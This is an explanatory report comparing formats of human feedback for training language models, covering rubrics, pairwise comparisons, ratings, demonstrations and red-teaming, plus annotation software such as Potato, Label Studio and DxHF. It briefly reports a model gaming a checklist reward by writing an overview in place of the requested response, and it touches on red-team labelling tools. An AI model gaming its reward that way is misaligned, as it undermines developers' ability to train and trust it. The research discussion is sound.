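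For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level. The lawyer either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in three pairs, and the format alternated from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. The researchers checked how well each format reproduced the intended order of the documents.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
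|---|---|---|
| Win rate (how often one judgment favoured the higher level) | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task into a single order of the three levels. With three levels, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum d^2$$

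where $d$ is the distance between a level's intended place and the place it received. The correct order scores 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1.

Pooling makes the gap look larger than it is for a single judgment. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is right 67 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time. If each is right 54 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 64 percent of the time. The correlations therefore describe what a developer gets from a large panel of lawyers, while the win rates describe what it gets from one lawyer.

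The rubrics did poorly mainly because they rarely separated the documents. When the researchers compared two quality levels on one criterion, both documents had earned the same points about three quarters of the time. The rubrics also ranged from 2 to 26 criteria, and two or three criteria can hardly distinguish three levels of quality. Different rubrics might have done better.

The intended order may also have been wrong. When GPT-5.4 graded the documents, the "excellent" ones earned the most points for content but lost the most for faults, so the three levels had nearly equal totals. Some of those deductions may have been deserved. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in only 56 percent of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 75 percent. These groups had only seven and three members, but the pattern gives some reason to doubt that the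 prompts produced what senior lawyers value.

Length is a bigger problem, because the document from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. The lawyers can't simply have picked the longer document, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time. To see how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again, with the weaker document replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old version had been shorter. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

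Suppose that being longer adds $L$ to a document's chance of winning and that everything else about the excellent document adds $Q$. Then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. Length is therefore associated with about 66 percent of the excellent documents' advantage over chance, with a margin of error that runs from 44 to 94 percent. This need not be a bias, since a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker documents may have changed more than their length. The follow-up involved no rubric scoring, so it leaves open how far comparisons would lead rubrics if all the documents were equally long.

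The lawyers' speed is also hard to interpret. Each document appeared in two of the three pairs, which saved some reading, but two minutes is still very little time for two legal documents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have used shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

All eight language models tested as judges also matched the intended order more often when comparing than when scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89 percent of comparisons but only 47 percent of the time when scoring with the rubrics. The same doubts about length apply to these results.

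### The same pairs, rated and compared

No lawyer judged the same task in both formats, so *JudgmentBench* can't show whether people contradict themselves when the format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, with 33 students on a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Each student received about 40 pairs, and two students judged each pair. The students rated each response from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they also chose the better response in each pair or said that neither was better.

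The students agreed about equally well in both formats. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, with larger disagreements given more weight. This counts against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. But a student's two ratings agreed with their direct choice for only 60 percent of pairs.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that ratings and comparisons *disagreed* about 60 percent of the time, which looks like a much worse result. They collected both kinds of judgment from people for 500 pairs of responses and from GPT-3.5 for 42,000 pairs. In both studies, most of the conflicts involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other.

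| Who judged | Same verdict | Tie in one format only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| People (Bansal and colleagues) | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 (Bansal and colleagues) | 42% | 49% | 9% |

Ties are easy to explain, since someone who thinks C is slightly better than B may still give both a 5 because the scale is too coarse to show the difference. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people gave equal ratings to 41 percent of pairs but called only 31 percent equal when they compared them. The two formats also produced opposite winners, which are harder to dismiss, in about a third of the pairs for which people named a winner in both.

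Even so, neither study proves that the format caused the reversals, because neither had people repeat the same format. The repeated ratings in the PRISM data suggest that some people would have changed their minds anyway. Two students who both made comparisons agreed on 59 percent of pairs, which is about how often a single student's verdicts matched across the two formats.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the formats measure different things, partly because students mostly disagreed about different pairs in each format. Random mistakes would produce that pattern too. An example from Bansal and colleagues is more suggestive. Annotators who compared two responses preferred a dense one to another they found dull, while those who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Perhaps a dull response seems duller next to a lively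 one, while readers who see a response on its own are more likely to check it against the request.

### What reward models learn from each format

These differences matter for training only if they affect the reward model. NVIDIA tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where annotators rated two responses and then chose between them in the same task. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the recorded preference. The equivalent correlation in the student study was 0.55, but NVIDIA's annotators made both judgments together, and the company averaged several people's answers after discarding outliers. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

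The reward models scored almost the same on RewardBench, a standard test. One trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons raised the score to 93.7, which suggests that each format contained a little information that the other lacked.

But the scores they produce have different uses. The ratings model's scores normally fall between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the annotators' scale, so a developer can discard every demonstration that scores below 3. NVIDIA's best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

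Whether ratings or comparisons look better for training may also depend on the format used for testing. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 responses from a small model. Human judges then evaluated the chosen responses against an older OpenAI model's answers. When the judges made comparisons, the ratings-trained reward model raised the small model's win rate by 5.3 points and the comparison-trained one raised it by 11.2. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. The 0.7-point difference under ratings, measured on 553 instructions, could easily be chance, but the comparison-trained reward model's large lead had disappeared. A developer who tests a model only in the format used to train it may therefore overestimate that format's benefits.

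### Rubrics against other rewards

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training the same small model on medical questions. The first row of the table is for supervised fine-tuning. In the other rows, an LLM judge supplied the reward.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, imitated directly | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
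| The same rating, with a reference answer to consult | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points to the score from plain ratings, and combining the two added 12. Demonstrations are still useful despite the low score for imitation, since the best method started from reference answers. But HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, where that advantage should largely disappear, the relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7 percent, compared with up to 31 percent on HealthBench.

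Rubrics also helped LLM judges of every size score a practitioner-approved medical answer above a deliberately altered version. The alternative to rubrics in this experiment was an overall rating of one answer at a time, whereas in *JudgmentBench* it was a direct comparison between answers. The two results may therefore be compatible, since rubrics could well rank answers better than unaided ratings do but worse than comparisons do.

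In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested two reward models trained on preferences, a kind of alternative that Gunjal and colleagues did not include. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions, and a judge scored pairs of responses on every item. For items that a program could check exactly, such as the number of commas, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. The response with the higher weighted score became the preferred one in a pair for DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. In comparison runs, a reward model or a judge without a checklist chose the preferred response.

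| What chose the preferred response | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Both tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. Only the checklist improved the model on all five tests in the study. Skywork, which then ranked fourth on RewardBench, lowered the model's scores on two of them, but it beat the checklist by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. A checklist drawn from the user's instructions naturally teaches a model to follow instructions, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the results.

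The checklists also had a loophole. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and in a suitable tone, and they gave this requirement the maximum weight.

### Why a better measure may be a worse reward

A measure that puts existing answers in the right order can still fail as a reward, because a model trained with it keeps searching for answers with high scores. For the legal documents, a reward model that had learned only to prefer length would recover the intended order in 99.3 percent of pairs, far more often than the lawyers did. But a model trained with it would learn to write ever longer memos.

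A rubric can give most documents the same marks, which makes it a poor measure and provides little signal for training. But a developer can read the rubric, find the missing criterion and add it, as Viswanathan and colleagues did.

The training method can also matter more than the format. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* project, a version of Llama 3.1 scored 55.7 on a test of hard user questions before training and about 53 after DPO on the comparisons. The same starting model reached 85.0 after reinforcement learning with a reward model built from the ratings and comparisons. A language model graded the test, and the answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning were about 45 percent longer, which may account for part of the gain. *JudgmentBench* involved no training, so its results are not evidence that lawyers' comparisons would make a better reward than their rubrics.

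### Converting one format into another

Several projects convert data from one format to another, but each conversion loses some information. This suggests that the formats don't record the same judgment, so a developer can't simply collect one and calculate the others.

To convert ratings into preference pairs, the developer treats the response with the higher rating as the winner. Equal ratings produce no pair, so the slight preferences that annotators still have between those responses are lost. The conversion also discards the overall level of the ratings, because a 5 and a 4 produce the same preference as a 2 and a 1. In early experiments, NVIDIA found that pairs converted from ratings trained comparatively weak reward models. Its researchers suspect that people who rate responses individually are not thinking about which of the two they would choose.

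Turning rubric scores into pairs by comparing totals hides the criteria behind the scores. Under the tenancy lawyer's revised rubric, an answer that only explains ordinary wear ties with one that only covers local rules and the itemised list, so these two very different answers produce no pair. Viswanathan and colleagues reduced the number of uninformative pairs by keeping only the 40 percent of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item.

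Developers can turn an edit into a preference pair by labeling the edited answer the winner and the original the loser, as Meta did for Llama 3. If a lawyer changes "within 14 days" to "within the period set by local law", the edit shows exactly what was wrong, but the pair contains two long, almost identical texts and doesn't mark the changed words. DPO can fail on such pairs. The conversion also treats a corrected comma and a corrected legal error alike, unless the developer records how much each edit mattered.

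**Preferences to rubrics.** Researchers can ask a language model to find written principles that explain a set of choices, then check whether those principles reproduce the choices. Different principles may fit the same choices equally well. For the legal documents, "prefer the longer one" would fit the intended order almost perfectly. Because the principles are written down, someone can spot this shortcut and delete it.

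**Comments to rubrics.** In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) tried to recover reviewers' criteria from their margin comments on a draft. A language model writes a rubric from the comments, uses it to predict what a reviewer would say about other passages, and revises it where the predictions fail. On a scale from 0 to 10, the predictions' average match with the real comments was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one.

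Much of what reviewers cared about was therefore still missing, and the average makes the method look better than it is. In seven of the nine tasks, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so the method had a rubric to recover. In the two tasks with real feedback, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The method also received the passages that reviewers had commented on, so it didn't have to identify which passages needed comments.

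### All feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020 that these formats are less different than they look. In their account, which they call reward-rational choice, every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options. As Metz and colleagues explain, it covers demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and direct rewards, so a developer can build reward models for all of them in a standard way. In a simplified form, the probability that a person chooses option $c$ from the set $C$ is

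$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\lambda r(c')}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of option $c$, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. At $\lambda = 0$, they choose at random.

For a comparison, the set contains the two responses on the screen, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the set contains every answer the annotator could have written. For an edit, it contains the original and every possible revision. A rubric mark is a choice between "met" and "not met", though the developer also has to decide how many points of reward to give for "met".

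The best theoretical case for treating the kinds of data as one thing is that a developer can fit a single reward function to all of them. The developer calculates the probability of each record under a candidate reward function, multiplies the probabilities together, and looks for the function that makes the whole collection most likely. Each kind of record then supplies information the others lack. For example, a comparison shows that answer C is better than B, and a demonstration shows what an even better answer would contain. NVIDIA's small gain from combining ratings with comparisons fits this view.

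The result depends heavily on which options the developer puts in the set. Suppose a person picks the best option 88 percent of the time, with $\lambda = 1$ and all the other options equally good. The best option must then lead by a reward of about 2 if there is one alternative, and by about 8.9 if there are 1,000. The advantage inferred from a written answer therefore depends on how many other answers the developer assumes the writer considered. If a lawyer leaves out itemised lists only because of never having heard of them, the developer may wrongly infer a preference for answers without them.

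The account also requires people to apply the same reward function in every format. It allows for random reversals, since $\lambda$ accounts for mistakes and could differ between formats, but modeling annotators who systematically favor density when comparing and penalize it when rating would take two reward functions. An experiment could test this by having the same people judge the same pairs twice in each format. If their verdicts changed no more often between formats than within the less consistent format, a single reward function might be enough.

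Adversarial prompts fit worst because a red teamer chooses a prompt rather than a response, and does so expecting the response to be bad. A developer could reverse the sign of the reward to account for this, but an attack's success depends on the model's weaknesses, which are not part of anyone's preferences.

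## What annotation software must do for each kind

The design of the annotation screen can influence annotators' answers, just as the format of a question can. The table lists what the software must do for each kind of data.

| Kind of data | What the annotator needs on screen | Which model the software connects to | What the manager needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A long-form editor, source documents and saved drafts | Optional: a model that writes a first draft | Tracked changes and a review stage |
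| Preference rankings | Answers side by side, in random order | The latest version of the model in training | A record of each answer's position and model version |
| Adversarial prompts | A live conversation and labels for the outcome | The model under attack | Duplicate and coverage tracking, restricted access and exposure limits |
| Rubric scores | An editor for criteria and weights, then a marking sheet | An LLM judge for trial runs | Rubric versions and agreement on each criterion |

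### Demonstrations: sources, drafts and review

An annotator who writes a short answer from memory needs little more than a text box, but one who works from documents needs help keeping track of them. IBM built RAGAPHENE for the chatbot conversations that Rosenthal and colleagues studied. The tool highlights words that an answer shares with a retrieved passage, which makes it easier to spot claims without a source. The highlighting can mislead, since an answer can repeat a passage's words and misstate its meaning.

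RAGAPHENE also shows hints about likely problems, such as passages that the annotator hasn't marked as relevant or irrelevant, or very few edits to the model's draft. Few edits may mean that the annotator accepted the draft without reading it or that the draft was good, so a reviewer still has to check.

Long tasks also need a different kind of queue. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that several workers can't build parts of one conversation in parallel without spoiling it. The software therefore has to reserve the conversation for one person for an hour or more and save unfinished work. A queue for quick labels might give the task to someone else after ten minutes.

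### Rankings: fresh answers in a fair layout

For rankings, the software has to fetch new answers from the current model, because old comparisons become outdated. The commercial platform Labelbox has a live editor that collects answers from up to ten models, including a customer's own. If the software records which model version generated each answer, it can remove unjudged pairs from the queue when the developer replaces the model.

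The software should show the two answers in random order because some annotators favour one side of the screen. If they choose the left-hand answer 55 percent of the time when two answers are equally good, a new model whose answers always appear on the left will seem to beat an equally good model by 55 to 45. Random placement cancels out this bias on average, and recording each answer's position lets the manager measure it.

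The layout can also change how accurately people compare answers. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a screen that splits two long answers into short claims, each with one piece of information. Less relevant claims appear in paler grey, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. For the tenant's question, a line might connect "the landlord must return the deposit within 14 days" in one answer with "the deadline depends on local law" in the other.

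The researchers recruited 160 people, who each judged five pairs with DxHF and five on an ordinary screen. They picked the right answer 66.3 percent of the time with DxHF and 61.6 percent without it. Among the 138 people who expressed some uncertainty, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Participants took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

The extra time looks like good value. At the study's pay rate of £12 an hour, it cost about 6 pence per comparison. A developer with the ordinary screen could instead ask three people about each pair and take the majority choice, which would be right about 67 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent and the pairs equally hard. A single judgment with DxHF was nearly as accurate and needed only one person to read the answers.

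However, the study counted an answer as right if it was the one marked as preferred in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and the company's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers just 63 percent of the time. The study also used only ten pairs, all fairly similar in length. The result could differ for pairs with large differences in length, where annotators may be most tempted to take a shortcut.

A follow-up with 36 people tested which features helped. Each person judged three pairs with each version of the screen. They chose correctly 72 times out of 108 (66.7 percent) with the full screen, 71 times (65.7 percent) without the lines and 68 times (63.0 percent) without the grey text. These differences could easily be due to chance.

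Shi and colleagues say that DxHF suits comparisons of facts but not overall judgments of tone, style or coherence. An answer about the deposit might make all the right claims and still sound cold or give its advice in a confusing order. One participant warned that people might stop reading each answer as a whole.

GPT-4 writes the claims and occasionally adds or changes words despite instructions to keep the original wording. If it dropped "usually" from "the landlord can usually deduct unpaid rent", annotators would be judging a stronger claim than the one in the answer. Annotators can close the extra panel and read only the original answers, which some participants preferred for simple questions.

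### Adversarial prompts: a live target and a controlled record

A red teamer needs to have a live conversation with the model under attack. Label Studio, a widely used annotation tool from HumanSignal, has a chat screen that comes close to this. *Fine-Tune an Agent with an LLM*, from Label Studio, explains how annotators can use the screen to talk to any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, with questions about the conversation displayed alongside. This setup requires the paid Enterprise edition.

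HumanSignal designed the screen to collect conversations for fine-tuning, and two of its settings would cause problems in red teaming. Annotators can edit the model's replies, which they need to do when writing demonstrations, but a red teamer's edits would erase the record of what the model wrote. The template also requires at least four messages, so a red teamer whose first message succeeded would have to continue the conversation. A developer can change both settings.

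Reviewers need another screen for sorting finished attempts. Label Studio's *How to build a labeling tool for LLM red team and jailbreak* describes one in which the reviewer sees a prompt with two model responses, chooses the less safe one, selects the attack method from a menu, highlights the words that made the attack work and adds a short explanation. This screen suits single-prompt attacks, but not longer ones such as the landlord's request for a fake invoice.

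The guide recommends that companies run the software on their own systems and, once the review is over, delete any attacks that still work. It also suggests exporting the results to test suites. A developer who wants to keep a working attack as a test therefore needs to store it somewhere else, with equally strict access.

Duplicate detection, coverage and exposure limits don't appear in the guide, so a developer would have to add them:

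- Duplicate detection has to compare the method and topic of an attack as well as its exact words.
- For coverage, the software can count the attempts on each planned topic and offer annotators the topics with the fewest.
- Exposure limits only work if the software knows how much disturbing material a person has seen in all their projects, including those run by other teams.

### Rubrics: criteria that change

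Some companies don't use a special tool for writing rubrics. In a first-person account excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter named Fowler describes typing rubrics into Airtable, a general-purpose program for tables, and waiting on a Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

A table can hold the criteria and points, but changing them makes old and new scores hard to compare. The tenancy lawyer raised the criterion about ordinary wear from three points to five. An answer that meets only this criterion scores 3 out of 8 (0.38) under the old rubric and 5 out of 10 (0.50) under the new one. If the developer compares these scores, the model will seem to have improved even though the answer is the same. The software should therefore save the rubric's version with every mark and make it easy to regrade old answers.

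The scoring form also has to suit the type of rubric. *Multi-Criteria Rubric Evaluation*, part of the documentation for the open-source annotation tool Potato, describes a grid for rating answers on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The manager sets the criteria and the scale in the project's configuration, which works well when every answer is rated on the same criteria. If an expert has written a different rubric for each prompt, the software has to load the criteria along with the prompt.

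Annotation software should let a rubric's writer test the rubric with an LLM judge before a developer trains on it. According to Potato's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tool can run a judge on answers that people have already marked and measure how well the judge's marks agree with theirs. It can also give the judge people's corrections as examples. The developer then needs different answers for the next test, because the judge has already seen the correct marks for the ones used as examples.

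Graders may trust a judge too much if they can see its reasoning. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem while building AI search for the Chinese app RedNote. One group of annotators scored answers without seeing the judge's reasoning, while another could read it and check its citations. Senior experts settled disagreements between the groups. Software for this process has to control which parts of a record each group can see.

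RedNote's team also tested every new version of its judge before using it. The new version had to do at least as well as the previous one on a fixed set of examples, and then run stably in the background of the live service.

### The case for one product

General annotation platforms already have most of these features. Potato's *Choosing the Right Annotation Type* lists a text box with a minimum length, an editor that tracks changes, screens for comparing and ranking answers, and the rubric grid. *Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) reports 39 types of annotation task, as well as support for live conversations with AI agents. By October 2026, Potato's website gave a total of 80 types.

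A manager could therefore collect all four kinds of data in Potato by writing a different configuration for each project. Potato can also export each prompt with an answer for supervised fine-tuning, or with a chosen and a rejected answer for DPO.

General tools can also support careful variations in screen design. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used Potato to compare annotators who worked unaided with annotators who saw a model's suggested labels in one of three formats.

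Separate products can also divide work that belongs together. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a Mercor project in which the same people wrote a prompt, an ideal response and the criteria for judging responses. This makes sense because a lawyer who has just researched deposit law to write an answer already knows what a rubric should check. If the answer and the rubric were in different products, someone could correct a legal error in one and forget to correct it in the other.

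OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to collect open training data for chatbots, used a single website where volunteers wrote prompts and replies, labelled them, and ranked the replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

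The website stored each conversation as a tree, with the first prompt at the root and several possible replies to each message. Volunteers first checked the prompt, and if they found it unsuitable, the site dropped the tree before anyone wrote replies. Otherwise, other volunteers added replies, labels and rankings until the tree was complete. The site could also offer more of whichever task was most needed.

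Using one website made it easy to use one kind of data to check another. Volunteers earned extra points for a reply if others ranked it highly and could lose points if others marked it as spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most reports and negative labels across all tasks. A company with separate products for demonstrations and rankings would have to connect them to get the same benefits.

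Annotation software can also collect two kinds of judgment on one screen, as it did in NVIDIA's project. RedNote's experts likewise gave detailed scores and an overall ranking in a single interface.

A specialised design doesn't always need a separate product. Shi and colleagues built DxHF as a panel that opens when the annotator presses a button, and intended it to fit into existing web applications. A general platform could include it for difficult factual comparisons but not for poems.

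Using one annotation tool for all four kinds of data also reduces maintenance. Potato, for example, connects to nine sources of paid workers or volunteers. When Amazon's Mechanical Turk closed on September 30, 2026, a company with a separate tool for each kind might have had to replace four connections instead of one.

### What the kinds can share

The OpenAssistant website gave volunteers separate tasks, each with its own instructions, for writing a reply, labelling a message and ranking replies. Replies earned more points than prompts because they took more effort. So many people wanted to write prompts that the site used a lottery to choose which prompts to continue.

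The project also avoided some of the hardest requirements. People wrote about 95 percent of the messages, so the site didn't need to keep fetching answers from a model in training. Kilcher and colleagues list no task in which volunteers attacked a model or wrote criteria for a particular prompt. The volunteers did rate messages on fixed qualities such as creativity and politeness, which resembles the older form of rubric scoring.

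*Uni-RLHF*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, has a similar limit. It collected five types of feedback on one platform and converted them to a standard format. The platform was for training agents by reinforcement learning, and annotators compared clips of recorded behaviour, rated them or marked important moments. This supports the case for a common format for judgments, but none of the five types required people to write an answer or provoke a failure.

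The table separates the services that one system could provide from the details that would still vary.

| Service | What all four kinds can share | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Sign-in, training records and permissions | Who may see harmful conversations |
| Queues | Assigning tasks and tracking progress | How long one person keeps a task, and when it goes out of date |
| Storage | Prompts, versions and backups | The fields in each record, and when to delete it |
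| Payment | Bank details and invoices | What counts as paid work |
| Audit | A log of who changed what, and when | Which changes the software allows |

Payment rules must suit the kind of data being collected. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertised $50 an hour for hard mathematics problems, but half of the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. Writers earned nothing for a problem the model quickly solved. One payment system could handle all this, but paying only when the model fails would make no sense for demonstrations or rankings.

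If every kind of work shares a time tracker that measures typing, the tracker could push people comparing answers to choose before they have finished reading. Mercor used software that asked workers whether they were still working if they didn't type for several minutes, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Verge article. The company could also deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Someone writing a demonstration types often, but an annotator comparing two long answers may spend minutes just reading.

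The remaining parts are harder to share because the work differs. A demonstration writer researches and revises, a ranker reads and chooses, a red teamer adapts to the model's last reply, and a rubric writer tests criteria on sample answers. Each needs a different connection to a model. A red teamer needs a target model running with the safeguards the developer wants to test, whereas a rubric writer needs a judge model that stays the same between trials. The quality checks differ too, so a dashboard that measures every project by annotator agreement would be of little use for demonstrations or attacks.

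Labelbox's *How to generate data for model comparison and RLHF* describes one editor for human preferences and a separate one for generating data.

### Custom screens and ready-made tools

Some practitioners recommend keeping the shared services and building a new screen for each job. *Vibe Coding a Custom Annotation UI* (Abdallah, 2025) describes building one in an afternoon with AI coding tools. Langfuse, a platform for monitoring and evaluating AI applications, provided the queues, login and storage. Abdallah argues that a default screen "serves everyone, which means it serves no one perfectly", but advises people to keep the standard screen if they are the only reviewer or if it displays their data well, because a custom one needs maintenance.

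HumanSignal now sells a similar arrangement. In June 2026, it announced that customers of Label Studio Enterprise could describe a screen to an AI agent, which would write the code (HumanSignal, 2026). *Vibe Code Any Labeling or Evaluation Interface with Label Studio Enterprise* calls the company's older library of ready-made parts "a ceiling" and reports that one customer reduced clicks and keystrokes by 90 percent. Fewer clicks save time but don't show that the data improved.

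hamel.dev's *Should I build a custom annotation tool or use something off-the-shelf?* is more forceful and recommends a custom tool in most cases. It estimates that teams with one improve their product about ten times faster, but gives no data. It accepts that a ready-made tool may be justified for a company that coordinates dozens of annotators in different places under strict access controls, as many suppliers of training data do.

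These are opinions, and two of them come from companies that sell the services custom screens are built on. All three sources also focus more on evaluating AI systems than on producing training data. Still, researchers build their own screens when the material requires it. For *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of systems that check answers, they made a web page that showed a question, a reference answer and four model responses, displayed mathematical formulas properly, and let annotators mark all four responses with checkboxes.

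Ready-made tools may stop being developed. Argilla, an open-source platform for preference data and other alignment work, has had no release since March 2025. According to Potato's website, Argilla's maintainers plan no new features, and the free edition of Label Studio has received only security fixes since March 2026. Potato competes with both, so buyers should check these claims, but any company that depends on an outside tool needs a way to export its data.

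No published experiment appears to compare one general product with specialised products for all four kinds of data. Existing comparisons cover narrower tasks, and the specialised tool's developers usually ran them. *COMMENTATOR* (2024) reports that annotators identified the languages in mixed-language text five times faster with its tool than with the next best one. In *HandyLabel* (2025), 46 people compared a tool for labelling with hand gestures to Label Studio after only watching videos of the two.

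The nearest comparison for alignment data appears in *AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026). They built a tool for writing answers from source documents and compared it with Label Studio. Fifteen people used both tools, in random order, to answer questions about 60 short German texts. They had to find the relevant texts, highlight passages and write an answer.

| | Label Studio | AIANO |
|---|---|---|
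| Median time | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of highlighted texts that were relevant | 87% | 89% |
| Share of relevant texts that people found | 78% | 88% |

Unlike the Label Studio setup, AIANO let people search the full text of all the documents and used a language model to draft answers from the passages they highlighted. The study suggests that both features help, but they have little to do with specialisation, and a general product could offer them too. Khattab and colleagues checked whether people had found the right texts but didn't otherwise assess the quality of their written answers, so it's unclear whether the faster tool led to better or worse demonstrations.
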